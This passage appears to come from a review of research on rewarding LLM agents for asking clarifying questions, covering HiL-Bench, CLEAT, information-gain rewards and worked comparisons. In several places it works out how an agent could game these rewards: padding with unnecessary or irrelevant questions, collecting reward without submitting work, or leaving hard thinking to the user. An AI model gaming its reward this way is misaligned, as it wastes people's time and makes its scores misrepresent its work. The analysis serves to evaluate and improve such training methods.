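*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised a model's Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for solving them. Training on one type of task improved results on the other, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. But every task in both sets lacked some information, so the test can't show whether the trained model refrains from asking when nothing is missing.

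We can work out when this reward favours a question. In a task with four gaps, a hit earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55, and a miss loses 0.1. If $p$ is the chance of a hit, asking pays when

$$0.55\,p > 0.1\,(1-p),$$

which is true if $p$ is above about 15%. If resolving a gap is worth 30 and a question costs 10, as in the running example, the agent should ask only if $p$ is above 33%. If a question costs 0.5, the limit should be below 2%. The reward fixes one exchange rate between questions and gaps for everyone.

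An agent can therefore score well while asking many unnecessary questions. Four hits and eleven misses score 1.2 − 1.1 + 1 = 1.1, the same as two hits and no misses. An agent could also get the full reward by finding every gap, even if it then submitted no work. And since each gap counts the same, the reward doesn't encourage the agent to ask about dangerous gaps first.

Suri and colleagues also used their certainty measure as a reward to train small models to choose between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 36.5% accuracy to 55.0% with an ordinary reward, and to 65.2% when the reward increased with certainty for tool calls and with uncertainty for questions.

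That reward doesn't depend on the question's content. When asking is the right action, the model gets most of the reward for choosing to ask, writing at least 30 characters, and drafting a tool call with low certainty. It could do all three by leaving an unlimited field blank and asking an irrelevant question. Suri and colleagues don't report that their models did this, but longer training could encourage it.

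### Rewards for information

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to ask informative questions. They know the user's true goal during training and reward each question according to how much the exchange moves the model's beliefs towards that goal. A polite but uninformative question therefore gets no reward.

One method is to train a separate model to ask the questions and pair it with the agent. In a simulated customer-service test with five agents, adding this model improved the success rate by 3.7% over agents without clarification. It added only 0.3 steps per task, which suggests that the model didn't ask about everything.

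But an informative answer, like the one about the person's office, can be useless for the decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the person prefers can't help the agent choose between them, but asking for the latest acceptable arrival time can.

A reward for information also encourages broad questions. "Please describe everything you want from this trip" could change the model's beliefs more than any short question, and the agent has no reason to prefer the short one unless the reward subtracts something for the user's effort.

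### Running the task with and without the question

CLEAT, the training method that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, rewards a question for improving the result. At some point in a task, the program makes several copies of the situation with the same hidden user goal. In some copies the agent asks a particular question and then continues. In the others it carries on as it normally would, and may still ask questions of its own. The value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

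$$\text{value} = \bar U_{\text{ask}} - \bar U_{\text{proceed}}.$$

Suppose four copies of the flight assistant proceed without asking, and two book a suitable flight, for an average of 0.5. Four more copies ask about the arrival time, and three succeed, for an average of 0.75. That question is worth 0.25, the difference between the two averages. If another four ask about the airline and two succeed, that question is worth 0. Chance strongly affects results from so few copies, so the method needs many such comparisons.

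A second, smaller model learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from the same runs. The two train together because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. A question has no value if the agent ignores the answer, and little if the agent can solve the task alone. In use, the predictor proposes a question only if the question's predicted value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against their own versions of Dong and colleagues' calculation and Deng and colleagues' reward. The tests therefore compare calculation and training on the same model. The table shows some of the results. Telepathy is one of two settings they left out of CLEAT's training.

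| Method | Travel planning | Telepathy | Retail service | Questions with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 26.7% | 49.1% | 20.9% | 38.7% |
| Value calculation with a tuned threshold | 49.2% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 44.6% |
| Reward for information | 43.8% | 54.2% | 18.0% | 42.9% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 57.7% | 32.5% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, and on travel planning it beat the best alternative by 13 points. In several others its lead was about one point or less, which could be due to chance. The value calculation improved results in travel planning but worsened them in Telepathy, perhaps because such a small model estimates probabilities badly. The information reward's low score in retail service could also be due to chance.

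Even CLEAT's agent often stopped too early. On questions with missing information, it cleared up every necessary point in only 35% of cases.

CLEAT's reward comes closest to the value of information, but its main experiments mostly don't account for the person's time. The formula allows a penalty for each question, and Huang and colleagues set it to zero wherever a benchmark doesn't specify one. The agent then asks whenever it expects any gain, even if the answer would take somebody an hour to find. An agent trained this way could score well by leaving the hard thinking to the user.

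The method also needs situations that the program can copy and users who will answer the same question repeatedly, so it relies on simulated users. Ask2Decide showed that real people often leave out the fact that the agent needs, so a question that is valuable with a helpful simulated user may be much less valuable with a busy manager.

### Three doubts under each method

The agent with the quarterly figures was unsure which of eight offices the person worked in, which quarters to use, and whether the report would leave the company. The answers were worth 0, 30 and 50, respectively. The table shows how each method would score the three questions if its inputs were accurate. The SAGE-Agent scores apply if the reporting tool has a blank field for each item, and the Ask-F1 reward scores apply if the list of gaps contains the quarters and the readers but not the office.

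| Method | Office | Quarters | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues: value minus a cost of 10 | −10 | 20 | 40 |
| Suri and colleagues: rise in certainty | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fang and colleagues: does the output change? | no | yes | yes |
| Ask-F1 reward for a hit or miss | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected information, in bits | 3.00 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| CLEAT, with no cost for a question | 0 | 30 | 50 |

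SAGE-Agent and the information measure rank the useless question about the office first, because the office has the most possible values. Fang and colleagues' test and the Ask-F1 reward exclude that question but can't rank the other two, about the readers and the quarters. Only Dong and colleagues' calculation and CLEAT rank the question about the readers first, and they can do so only because somebody has specified that a leak would cost 5,000 and the wrong quarters would cost 100.

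The penalty for asking a question matters just as much. If the person is busy and the penalty is 40, the agent should still ask about the readers, for a gain of 10, but guess the quarters. Dong and colleagues' method would adjust as soon as somebody entered the new penalty. CLEAT's agent would need the penalty in its training score, and if the penalty varies from hour to hour, the agent would also need a way to tell how busy the person is.
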